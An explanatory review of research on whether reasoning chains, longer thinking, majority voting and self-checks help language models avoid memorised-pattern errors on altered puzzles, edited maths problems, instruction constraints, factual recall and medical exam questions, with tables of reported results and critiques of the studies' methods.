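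Results also depend on whether the answer can be worked out from the question or has to come from memory. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark in which thinking generally helped with arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games, but did little for simple factual questions and sometimes made the answers worse. Altered puzzles don't fit neatly into either group, because their answers follow from the text in a step or two, but the model may give a memorised answer instead.

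### Arithmetic with changed numbers

The clearest evidence for a benefit comes from Liu and colleagues, who changed one number in school maths problems and counted how often models still gave the old answer. They tested three sizes of a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, in 11 languages including English, Chinese and Swahili. The table shows how often the old answer appeared without and with a chain of thought. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

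| Model size | English | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili | Average, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31% → 25% | 33% → 16% | 51% → 32% | 52% → 19% | 38% → 23% |
| 14 billion | 27% → 16% | 29% → 13% | 43% → 28% | 47% → 22% | 34% → 18% |
| 32 billion | 32% → 20% | 28% → 19% | 47% → 26% | 37% → 22% | 33% → 20% |

With a reasoning chain, models gave the old answer less often in all 33 combinations of model and language. About a tenth of the edits left the old answer correct, so even a perfect model would have given it that often, and the proportional reduction may be larger than the table suggests. After subtracting that tenth, the largest model's average rate of old answers fell from about 23 points to 10.

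However, Liu and colleagues kept only the problems that a model had already solved with its thinking off. This favours problems on which the model tends to give the old answer in that mode, so it may exaggerate the benefit of thinking. They also did not report how often the models gave the correct new answer, so thinking may have replaced some of the old answers with other mistakes.

In a second test, the researchers reworded the problems without changing the answers. The largest model solved 81% of the English problems without a chain of thought and 99% with one, which suggests that its direct answers depended more on the original wording. A chain of thought improved accuracy in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and language. The exceptions were the smallest model in Swahili and the middle one in Telugu, languages in which these models reason poorly.

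### How the first word sets the style of reasoning

A model with thinking switched on can still write a chain of reasoning too shallow to correct an error from a memorised pattern. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear chains, which go straight from one step to the next, from backtracking chains, which check and revise earlier steps. It studies small models that DeepSeek trained on a mixture of outputs from V3, which mostly reasons linearly, and R1, which often backtracks.

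In these models, the first word of the chain largely determined the style that followed. Starting with "Okay" led to long chains with a lot of checking, while starting with "To" led to short linear ones. The choice of opening changed accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the training examples never showed why one style suited a problem better than the other, so the models learned to choose by superficial cues.

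The choice of first word mattered for sums in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6. One question was 66 + 50. In base 10, these numbers are 48 and 35, and their sum, 83, is 146 in base 7. An 8-billion-parameter model began its reasoning with "First" and correctly worked out that six plus five makes one seven with four left over. It then answered 116, which is the sum of 66 and 50 in base 10. When the researchers made the reasoning begin with "Okay", the model converted the numbers to base 10, added them, and converted the sum back. It then added the original numbers directly in base 7, and got 146 both times.

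On such sums, the models tended to reason linearly by default, and forcing them to backtrack raised accuracy by up to 60%. This is good evidence that checking can correct errors from memorised patterns. But thinking was on in both conditions, so the result shows the effect of changing how the models reason, not of switching thinking on.

### Reasoning rigidity

The strongest evidence against switching thinking on comes from problems edited to rule out the usual solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called "reasoning rigidity", in which a model registers a condition but still follows a familiar line of reasoning that the condition excludes.

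The test set has 34 edited AIME problems, 50 edited MATH-500 problems, and 80 puzzles based on ten well-known ideas. GPT-4o-mini proposed the maths edits, o4-mini solved and filtered them, and a person reviewed the rest. The puzzles have trivial answers. In one, the model has to identify which of 12 coins is heavier after being told that they are all identical.

Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds:

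- In interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting a plain statement. The rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence seems to be an example. The edited version states that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model took this to mean temporarily infertile and gave the usual growing sequence.
- In input distrust, the model assumes that the user has made a mistake. One prompt stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
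- In partial instruction attention, the model uses only some of the conditions. This could explain what happened when an edited AIME problem stated that *z* was a positive real number. Models still treated it as a complex number, as in the original.

Four models ran with thinking off and on, and all four scored lower with thinking on in every set:

| Model | Edited AIME, off → on | Edited MATH-500, off → on | Edited puzzles, off → on |
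|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |

Gemini's losses are within the margins of error, as are Claude's on the maths problems. In both modes, the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so the comparison is mostly between short and long chains of reasoning.

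The maths results are weak evidence, because three of the six edited problems printed as samples have faulty answers. One asks for every *x* that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2$$

given that *x* is not 1. The answer key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct. Another problem assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters *a* to *i*, with the first six letters taking consecutive numbers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/*ghi*. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is only 1/84. A third asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

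A model that solved these problems correctly would lose marks, and a model that checks its work may be more likely to lose them. The answer key also looks unreliable because o4-mini solved the edited problems when the researchers built the set, but its answers later matched the key on only 19% to 25% of the AIME edits.

The puzzle results are harder to dismiss, because the puzzles have simple answers and the two Qwen3 models and Claude lost between 20 and 31 points with thinking on. Yan and colleagues had also found that thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on altered puzzles, though only by about 2 points. But the 80 puzzles repeat ten ideas, so a model that mishandles one idea can fail several puzzles for the same reason.

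Results from pairs of related models are more mixed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3 points lower than V3 on the edited puzzles, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 8 points higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. Jang and colleagues also tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, and four of them beat the ordinary model of the same size in plain accuracy on the AIME edits.

The claim that reasoning models do worse depends partly on a different measure, which counts only responses that show an understanding of the question. GPT-4o-mini judged understanding from the first 15 paragraphs of each response. On the edited puzzles, it judged that Qwen3-32B's responses showed an understanding of the conditions 96% of the time with thinking on and 84% with it off. Of those responses, 38% were correct with thinking on and 74% with it off. This suggests that, with thinking on, the model often identified the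 edited conditions but then reasoned its way back to the usual solution.

However, the measure probably favours direct answers. Fifteen paragraphs may cover a whole short response, so GPT-4o-mini could have classified it as a misunderstanding because its conclusion was wrong, which would exclude it from the calculation. In a long chain, the same mistake might come after the fifteenth paragraph and still count against the model.

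### Where the familiar solution enters the chain

To trace the familiar solution through a response, Jang and colleagues converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then compared it with worked solutions to the original and edited problems:

$$\text{contamination ratio}=\frac{\text{paragraphs closer to the original solution}}{\text{all paragraphs}}$$

Accuracy changed little while this ratio stayed below about 40%, then fell steeply. In the reasoning models' wrong responses, later parts of the chain tended to resemble the original solution more than earlier parts did, so the models often began with the edited problem and drifted towards the original. A brief reminder of the original did not usually make the answer wrong, which fits the idea that a chain can recover if it includes enough evidence against the memorised solution.

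The researchers also added a statement to Qwen3-32B's reasoning saying that the problem had no typos and that the model should follow the instructions. The best of three versions raised accuracy on the AIME edits from 30% to 43%, about the same as with thinking off. On the MATH-500 edits, accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, still below the 47% with thinking off. Treating the user's wording as a possible mistake may therefore explain much of the loss from thinking, at least in this model. Stopping the reasoning early also raised accuracy on the edited problems but lowered it on the originals.

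*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) examined errors that two models made only with thinking on. Over-analysis and misapplied rules were prominent in both. Misapplied rules resemble reasoning rigidity, but over-analysis can lead to a wrong answer even when the model hasn't mistaken the problem for a familiar one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a different shortcut. On multiple-choice questions about what people believe or intend, models often worked backwards from the options to justify one of them.

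No study from 2026 seems to have repeated Jang and colleagues' trivial puzzles on a current model with thinking on and off. In the closest test, by Avena and colleagues, thinking helped most models with counterintuitive probability problems, including an altered Monty Hall puzzle. Those problems need some calculation, whereas the trivial puzzles need almost none. The difference in results could come from the task, from a year of progress, or from both.

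### Instructions that go against a habit

A user's instructions can also conflict with a model's habits. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on two sets of prompts with explicit constraints, IFEval and ComplexBench. IFEval uses simple constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. ComplexBench combines several constraints that may depend on one another.

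Asking models to reason step by step usually lowered the share of constraints they met. Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The drops were much smaller for models trained to reason. With thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 points below it on ComplexBench.

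Li and colleagues read the cases in which reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped when a constraint required unusual text, such as using the letter "q" six times or leaving out the final punctuation mark. Planning seems to have overcome the model's usual way of writing here. Reasoning hurt when the model added a comment to a reply that was supposed to contain only a quotation, or added English to a reply in another language. These look like memorised-pattern errors, because chatbots habitually add explanations. Exceeding a word limit is less clearly a memorised-pattern error, since the model may have miscounted.

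One possible cause is that models give the constraint less weight after a long chain of reasoning. The researchers measured attention, the weight a transformer gives each earlier token, and found that models gave less of it to the constraint when they answered after reasoning. But attention is divided among all earlier tokens, and a long chain adds many of them, so some decrease is expected even if it does no harm.

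### Tasks with individual letters

Larni and colleagues tested tasks such as counting letters and recognising palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Everything needed for the answer is in the prompt. They used 400 English inputs and 400 random strings for the palindrome test, and varied how many worked examples the prompt contained. Qwen3.6-27B gave these results:

| Worked examples | Thinking off | Thinking on |
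|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

When the prompt included four examples, thinking lowered the share of real palindromes that the model recognised from 91% to 77%. With thinking on, the model made no errors on the other strings, so all its errors were wrong "no" answers. This could reflect a habit of answering "no", since most strings are not palindromes. But thinking helped when the prompt had no examples, so the examples must have contributed. Larni and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought introduces variation that can turn a right answer into a wrong one, though they did not test this.

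Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on four tasks where its accuracy was already high, which may only be a ceiling effect.

Most errors with letters probably have little to do with memorised text. Random strings were easier than English words in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity were the main influence. This is probably because one token often contains several letters of an English word, which makes them harder to count, whereas random strings break into shorter tokens.

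### Facts that the model must recall

Calderon and colleagues found that a chain of thought can help a model retrieve a fact, even though it cannot derive the fact from the prompt. With thinking on, GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reversed the usual order of the fact and 12 points on those that did not. But a chain of thought can also lead a model away from an answer it would have given directly.

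Wang and colleagues measured both effects in five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The last column shows how many of the correct direct answers became wrong with thinking on.

| Model size | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Net gain | Correct direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.9 points | 22% |
| 4 billion | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.3 | 15% |
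| 8 billion | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.2 | 14% |
| 14 billion | 10.45% | 6.75% | 3.7 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 10.22% | 6.27% | 4.0 | 10% |

Thinking helped overall at every model size, and it also raised the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' scores on five other sets of factual questions. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because a model that samples its answers can answer differently in two runs of the same mode. Comparing two runs with thinking off would have shown how many changes to expect from chance.

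One question was which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning behind such reversals often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Doubt can be useful in mathematics, where the model can check its answer by repeating the calculation, but in factual recall it may only bring up other associated names.

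Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem when they asked for the capital of Greece. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered "Athens" when its chain began with "The". When the chain began with "Okay", the model first wrote that Athens was the capital, then considered Thessaloniki and eventually chose it. By default, the models tended to write long chains on these questions, although shorter ones worked better. They had tended to write short chains on the base-7 sums.

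Training can reduce such losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning compares responses that all contain a chain of thought, so it can reward a chain for being better than the others even if the model would have done better without one. For each question, Wang and colleagues instead compared six responses with thinking on and two with it off. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with thinking on from 27.6% to 29.6% across the six sets of factual questions, and slightly improved its mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model improved when trained on questions where the two modes clearly differed in accuracy, but gained almost nothing from randomly chosen ones.

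## Do longer chains, repeated samples and self-checks bring further gains?

A model that already thinks before answering can use more computing power by writing a longer chain of thought, answering the question several times and taking a vote, or checking its own work. This should prevent more errors from memorised patterns only if the extra text adds evidence against the familiar answer instead of repeating what the model has already written.

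### Five tasks on which longer reasoning can hurt

After finding that longer reasoning did little harm on contest tasks such as Memo Trap, Gema and colleagues built five new tasks to look for conditions in which it does:

- In Misleading Math, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. In between come one to five distractors, which are irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two.
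- Misleading Python is the same task with snippets of computer code as the distractors.
- In Grades Regression, the model predicts a student's grade from habits such as hours of study and sleep. This counts as two tasks, because one version includes examples of other students and their grades and the other doesn't.
- Zebra Puzzles are logic grids in which the model uses clues to work out, for instance, which position the designer is in.

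The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they gave Claude and the open models a token budget and a keyword ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. In the natural set-up, they mentioned no budget, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. The controlled set-up is closer to an experiment, since a chain in the natural set-up may be long because the model has already gone wrong.

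| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both set-ups | Stable when controlled; slight fall when natural | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when natural |
| Misleading Python | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% when controlled; smaller fall when natural | Improved when controlled; mixed when natural | Little change |
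| Grades, no examples | Worse when controlled | No clear trend | Worse when controlled |
| Grades, with examples | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Zebra Puzzles | Rose, fell and recovered when controlled; fell when natural | Mostly no clear trend when controlled; fell when natural | Fell in both, most when natural |

Only some of these declines look like memorised-pattern errors. On the counting questions, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. That resembles the habit that made o1-mini subtract the small kiwis. When predicting grades, Claude Opus 4 did almost the reverse, abandoning a sensible expectation for a plausible but worse one. With longer reasoning, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. In the longest chains on the Zebra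 Puzzles, the models tried every arrangement and doubted sound deductions, which has little to do with familiar text.

Accuracy stayed high, with no such decline from longer reasoning, on four public sets of standard arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K and GSM-IC. GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to school problems. The harm therefore depends on the kind of misleading material, and an irrelevant sentence alone doesn't always cause it.

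A follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), used the natural set-up on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on two of them and less accurate on the other two. With misleading distractors, longer responses were less accurate on all four, for every model tested.

### Simple questions framed as famous paradoxes

In many of their chains, the models treated the counting questions as harder than they were. Gema and colleagues suspected the models had learned to expect a complicated solution whenever they met certain wording. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes.

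One question is based on the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. The question states that in a room of *n* people, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, because the text mentions "a room". In February 2025, Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who used chatbots.

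Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as their reasoning grew longer, in both set-ups. Their responses typically began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox or another famous problem, then applied that problem's complicated solution. These are clearly errors from memorised patterns, and longer reasoning made them more common. o3's accuracy was fairly stable across the reasoning lengths it chose itself.

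Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy in the controlled set-up, most of all for o3, whereas distractors lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the plain counting questions. This is probably because the extra material made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model responded to the actual question. The comparison works somewhat like a reworded control, since the question stays trivial but resembles the original less.

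These questions are odd enough that a person might also suspect a mistake and answer the real birthday problem instead. That could explain some of the wrong answers, but not why they became more frequent with longer reasoning. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on a model from late 2026.

### Going over the same ground

A longer chain does not always contain more ideas. Marjanović and colleagues divided DeepSeek-R1's chains into cycles. In the first and usually longest cycle, the model breaks the problem down and reaches a provisional answer. In later cycles, it reconsiders that answer. It sometimes tries a new approach, but it often returns to a formulation it has already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

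In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. R1 worked out that the answer was three, then repeatedly rechecked what "half that much" referred to and kept reaching the same conclusion.

On a harder problem, R1's repeated reconsiderations produced conflicting answers. The task was to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three must sit together. Treating the three as one block leaves six units, which can sit in 5! = 120 ways, and the three can swap places in 3! = 6 ways, so the answer is 720. R1 found 720 early. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, returned to that approach several times, and had reached 480 by its twentieth reconsideration.

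Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences that a chain repeats. Rumination rose with the difficulty of the problem and tended to be higher in wrong chains than in right ones. They describe two ways very long chains fail. The model may start on a wrong approach and never find a better one, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it during a check, and end with something else.

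If R1 first reads an altered puzzle as the famous original, returning to that reading ten times adds no evidence against the familiar answer. If its first reading is correct, each reconsideration could lead it to abandon that reading. The rumination study did not include altered puzzles, so it can't show how often either happens.

### Why long chains and wrong answers go together

In most data, wrong answers follow longer chains, but hard questions can produce both.

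Pooling results from easy and hard questions can make long chains look harmful even when they help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 10,000 on hard ones and gets 50% right. If it would have solved only 20% of the hard questions in 1,000 tokens, the extra reasoning raised its accuracy on them by 30 percentage points.

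One remedy is to compare several chains written for the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 chains per question from ten reasoning models. For most models, the shorter chains were still more accurate, especially on harder maths problems. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy on many competition problems rose with chain length up to a point and then fell. When R1 multiplied numbers, chain length mattered only for those of intermediate size, because it succeeded at any chain length with up to six digits and nearly always failed with more than twelve. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise reports that length makes a difference mainly on questions that a model can solve some of the time.

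Even this comparison doesn't settle the cause, because mistakes may themselves lengthen a chain as the model works to correct them. When Feng, Kempe and colleagues removed a model's abandoned attempts from its chain and let it continue, it reached the right answer more often. A rejected attempt therefore still influences the text that follows. On an altered riddle, a model might write out the famous solution, correctly reject it, and still be more likely to return to it.

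Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem has a best range of chain lengths, and that R1 often exceeds it. On GSM8K, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average, and the researchers could cut this by nearly half with little loss of accuracy. They warn against concluding that more thinking is useless, because a problem that is too hard for a short chain may still need a long one.

### Stopping the reasoning early

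Jang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how reasoning length affects performance on altered problems. They interrupted Qwen3-32B after a fixed number of tokens, added a sentence stating that the user's time was limited, and made it answer. The limits were 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens on the AIME problems and 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 on MATH-500.

| Limit | Edited AIME | Original AIME | Edited MATH-500 | Original MATH-500 |
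|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Medium | 39.7% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 76.5% |
| High | 36.0% | 57.4% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| None | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |

Every increase in reasoning length raised accuracy on the original problems and lowered it on the edited ones. At the low limit, the model did better on the edited AIME problems than on the originals, so many of the edited ones must need little work. The model answered the same problems at each limit, so differences in difficulty cannot explain why accuracy on the edited problems fell.

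The faulty answer keys in these sets may again make longer reasoning look worse than it is. The sets are also small, with margins of error of about 6 to 8 points, so only the larger differences are reliable. Still, the decline fits the finding that Qwen3's wrong chains tended to drift towards the original solution. A short limit isn't a general remedy, because it lowered the model's score on the original AIME problems by 44 points.

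### Does extra thinking only spread the answers out?

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reason past the point where they would have stopped. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait". In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

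They suggest that longer thinking mainly makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers lie along a line. The average answer is at a distance $d$ from the right one, and $s$ combines the spread of the answers with the margin within which an answer earns credit. The expected score is then

$$\text{expected score}\propto\frac{1}{s}\,e^{-d^2/2s^2}$$

This rises until $s$ equals $d$, then falls. If the answers cluster around a wrong value, spreading them out brings some closer to the right one. If they already cluster around the right value, any further spread lowers the score. When the researchers repeatedly sampled the smallest model, its answers did become more varied with each added "Wait".

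They call the early gains an illusion, which seems too strong, because the model gave more right answers and part of the increase may come from corrected mistakes. Picturing answers along a line also suits estimates better than riddles, where "mother" is no closer to the truth than "uncle". A growing spread alone would not explain the results of Jang and colleagues, because accuracy on the original problems kept rising over the lengths they tested.

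Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent errors from scattered ones. They asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average response is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its responses differ from one another. A model that wrongly answers "mother" every time has high bias and no variance. For each question in the science benchmark GPQA, the researchers compared responses with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. Accuracy was similar, but the errors varied much more after longer reasoning, so many of them probably did not come from recalling the same answer each time.

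By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy. It also made the errors slightly less scattered for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So a chain that happens to run long may be a sign of trouble even when a larger budget helps.

### Voting over repeated samples

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means sampling several answers to the same question and returning the most common one. The samples differ because the program picks each token partly at random.

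Suppose that a model gives the memorised wrong answer to a variant with probability *p*, and otherwise gives the right one. A vote of 15 is wrong if at least eight samples are wrong:

$$P(\text{vote wrong})=\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}p^k(1-p)^{15-k}$$

This is 79% for *p* = 0.6 and 21% for *p* = 0.4. The table shows how often the vote is wrong as the number of samples grows.

| Samples | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.4 |
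|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% |

Majority voting over repeated samples makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one. It therefore makes a memorised-pattern error more likely if the model usually makes it, and less likely if the model usually avoids it. Voting also magnifies the effect of anything that changes which answer is most common. If thinking lowers *p*, the chance of the error in one sample, from 0.6 to 0.4, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% with one sample and from 21% to 79% with a vote of 15.

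Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the result of a vote depends on whether the wrong answers agree. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that a correct answer given only 20% of the time can still win if the wrong answers all differ. Voting works worst when the wrong answers are all the same. It removes many arithmetic slips, which tend to produce different wrong answers, but is poorly suited to correcting recalled answers, which coincide because they come from the same memorised text.

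Voting among repeated samples can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer many of the questions correctly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised their average accuracy from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other, because a wrong answer was usually the most common one on those questions.

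Thinking makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, eight times per question, on five benchmarks. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers picked at random were the same. Turning thinking on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on MATH-500. The probability also rose in all nine comparisons that used only questions both modes often got wrong, so the increase didn't occur only because thinking leaves errors on fewer, harder questions.

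This agreement among wrong answers could mean that recalled answers make up more of the remaining errors, but a shared misreading or a tempting false step could also produce it. Thinking also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without thinking. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, this never reliably beat a plain vote.

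Several short chains can still use tokens better than one overlong chain. Ghosal and colleagues found that voting over independent chains was up to 22% more accurate than extending one chain with "Wait", within a budget of 16,000 tokens. They tested ordinary maths problems, where wrong answers probably vary more than they would on altered riddles. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 responses from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of responses, but the bias stayed the same.

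### Rereading, recalculating and running code

Unlike a vote, which only counts answers, a check can bring in new evidence. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra reasoning works best when something reliable can evaluate it, and may otherwise amplify mistakes. The errors a check can catch depend on what the model compares its answer with.

On the variant about presenters at a round table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes missed the new seating condition and gave the original problem's answer, 1/12. Rechecking the calculation would confirm 1/12, because the arithmetic is right for the problem the model solved. A program that simulated the original condition would also print 1/12. The model would have to reread the question to notice that the condition had changed.

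Running code helps with a different kind of habit. A model that can interpret base 9 numbers but tends to add in base 10 can avoid that error by writing a program that converts the numbers. A program can also try every possibility, so the model doesn't need a memorised method. But the model can still misread the question when translating it into code.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from *GSM-Symbolic* and their originals. The model either reasoned in words, wrote one program, or wrote and ran code step by step.

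| Method | Originals | New names and numbers | Solved only in the original form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.8% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 3.1% |
| Code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% |

Code brought no gain, and the small differences between the methods could be chance. One problem asks how many hours a week a man spends answering his pen pals' letters. The answer is three, but with step-by-step code the model answered six on all eight attempts at the original version. It seems to have counted the letters he received as well as those he wrote, and running each step did not correct this. The test was fairly easy, though, because the usual method still works on every edited problem, and accuracy was already so high that there was little room for improvement.

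Kutakh also cites older results from GSM-Plus, a benchmark with several kinds of edit. Changing the numbers reduced accuracy by 11.8% for methods that used code and 14.0% for reasoning in words. Adding irrelevant information reduced it by 41% to 44% with code and 32% to 39% without code. These results are consistent with the idea that code reduces errors in calculation but not in reading the question.

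On harder problems, code can correct errors that further reasoning does not. Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* For each problem, they took the majority vote of 16 responses from a model. The model then produced eight more answers, either by reasoning again or by writing programs, and if enough of these agreed on a different answer, it replaced the majority answer. More reasoning rarely changed the result. When at least six programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. When the majority vote was wrong, the original 16 responses included the right answer in only 43% of cases, so choosing more carefully among them could not have fixed the rest. The problems were not altered versions of famous ones, and the study doesn't separate memorised-pattern errors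 from others.

Asking a model to reconsider has mixed effects. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a cue to think again raised accuracy on maths problems from 32.2% to 40.6%, correcting 50,574 wrong answers but making 23,500 right answers wrong. On crossword clues, which give the model much less to check against than a calculation does, the cue corrected 5,380 answers and made 5,004 wrong.

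Direct evidence on rereading is scarce. The longer prompt that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried on altered puzzles asked the model to reread, but it also included many other instructions. Rereading also fails if the model notices the edit but mistakes it for a typo.

A model may even repeat a memorised-pattern error after identifying it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions in the style of the well-known bat-and-ball question. In that question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not the 10 cents that first comes to mind. In half the sessions, the models had to invent the questions, and reproducing a published one counted as a fault. In the other half, they could adapt existing trick questions, except those from the published tests.

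Only 59 of the first 256 questions (23%) met all the requirements. The models then had to explain what was wrong with each failed question, write advice for themselves, and try again. This raised the share of valid questions to 44%. But 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers classified led to another failure of the same kind. Reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved no more than the others.

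Not all of these faults were cases of copying, and common faults would sometimes recur by chance. The graders were also language models, and they agreed only moderately with human graders. Even so, the tested models had more help than a user's chatbot normally gets, because the researchers told them which questions had failed.

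## Does longer reasoning prevent habitual answers in medicine?

Most patients with a familiar set of symptoms have the disease those symptoms typically indicate, so a habitual diagnosis is usually right. Language models learn these associations from medical texts, which can lead to wrong answers when one detail makes a case different. Several studies have tested whether reasoning models take such details into account, but most compare different models, and few vary how long a single model reasons.

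### Exam questions without the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a public set based on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The check matters because exam questions often ask for the best option, so the second best may be defensible once the best is removed.

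The prompt told all six models to reason step by step.

| Model | Type | Original questions | Edited questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Other | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Other | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | Other | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Other | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

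The paper's text swaps the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but its table gives them alongside the accuracies they come from.

The four ordinary models answered 18 to 26 fewer questions correctly after the edit, even though they wrote out their steps. Prompting a model for a chain of thought is therefore not enough to prevent these errors. It may still have prevented some, but Bedi and colleagues did not test the models without it. The two reasoning models lost only 6 and 11 questions, which suggests that training for reasoning helps more than a prompt does. But they differ from the other four in many other ways, and the study did not include DeepSeek-V3, the closest match for R1.

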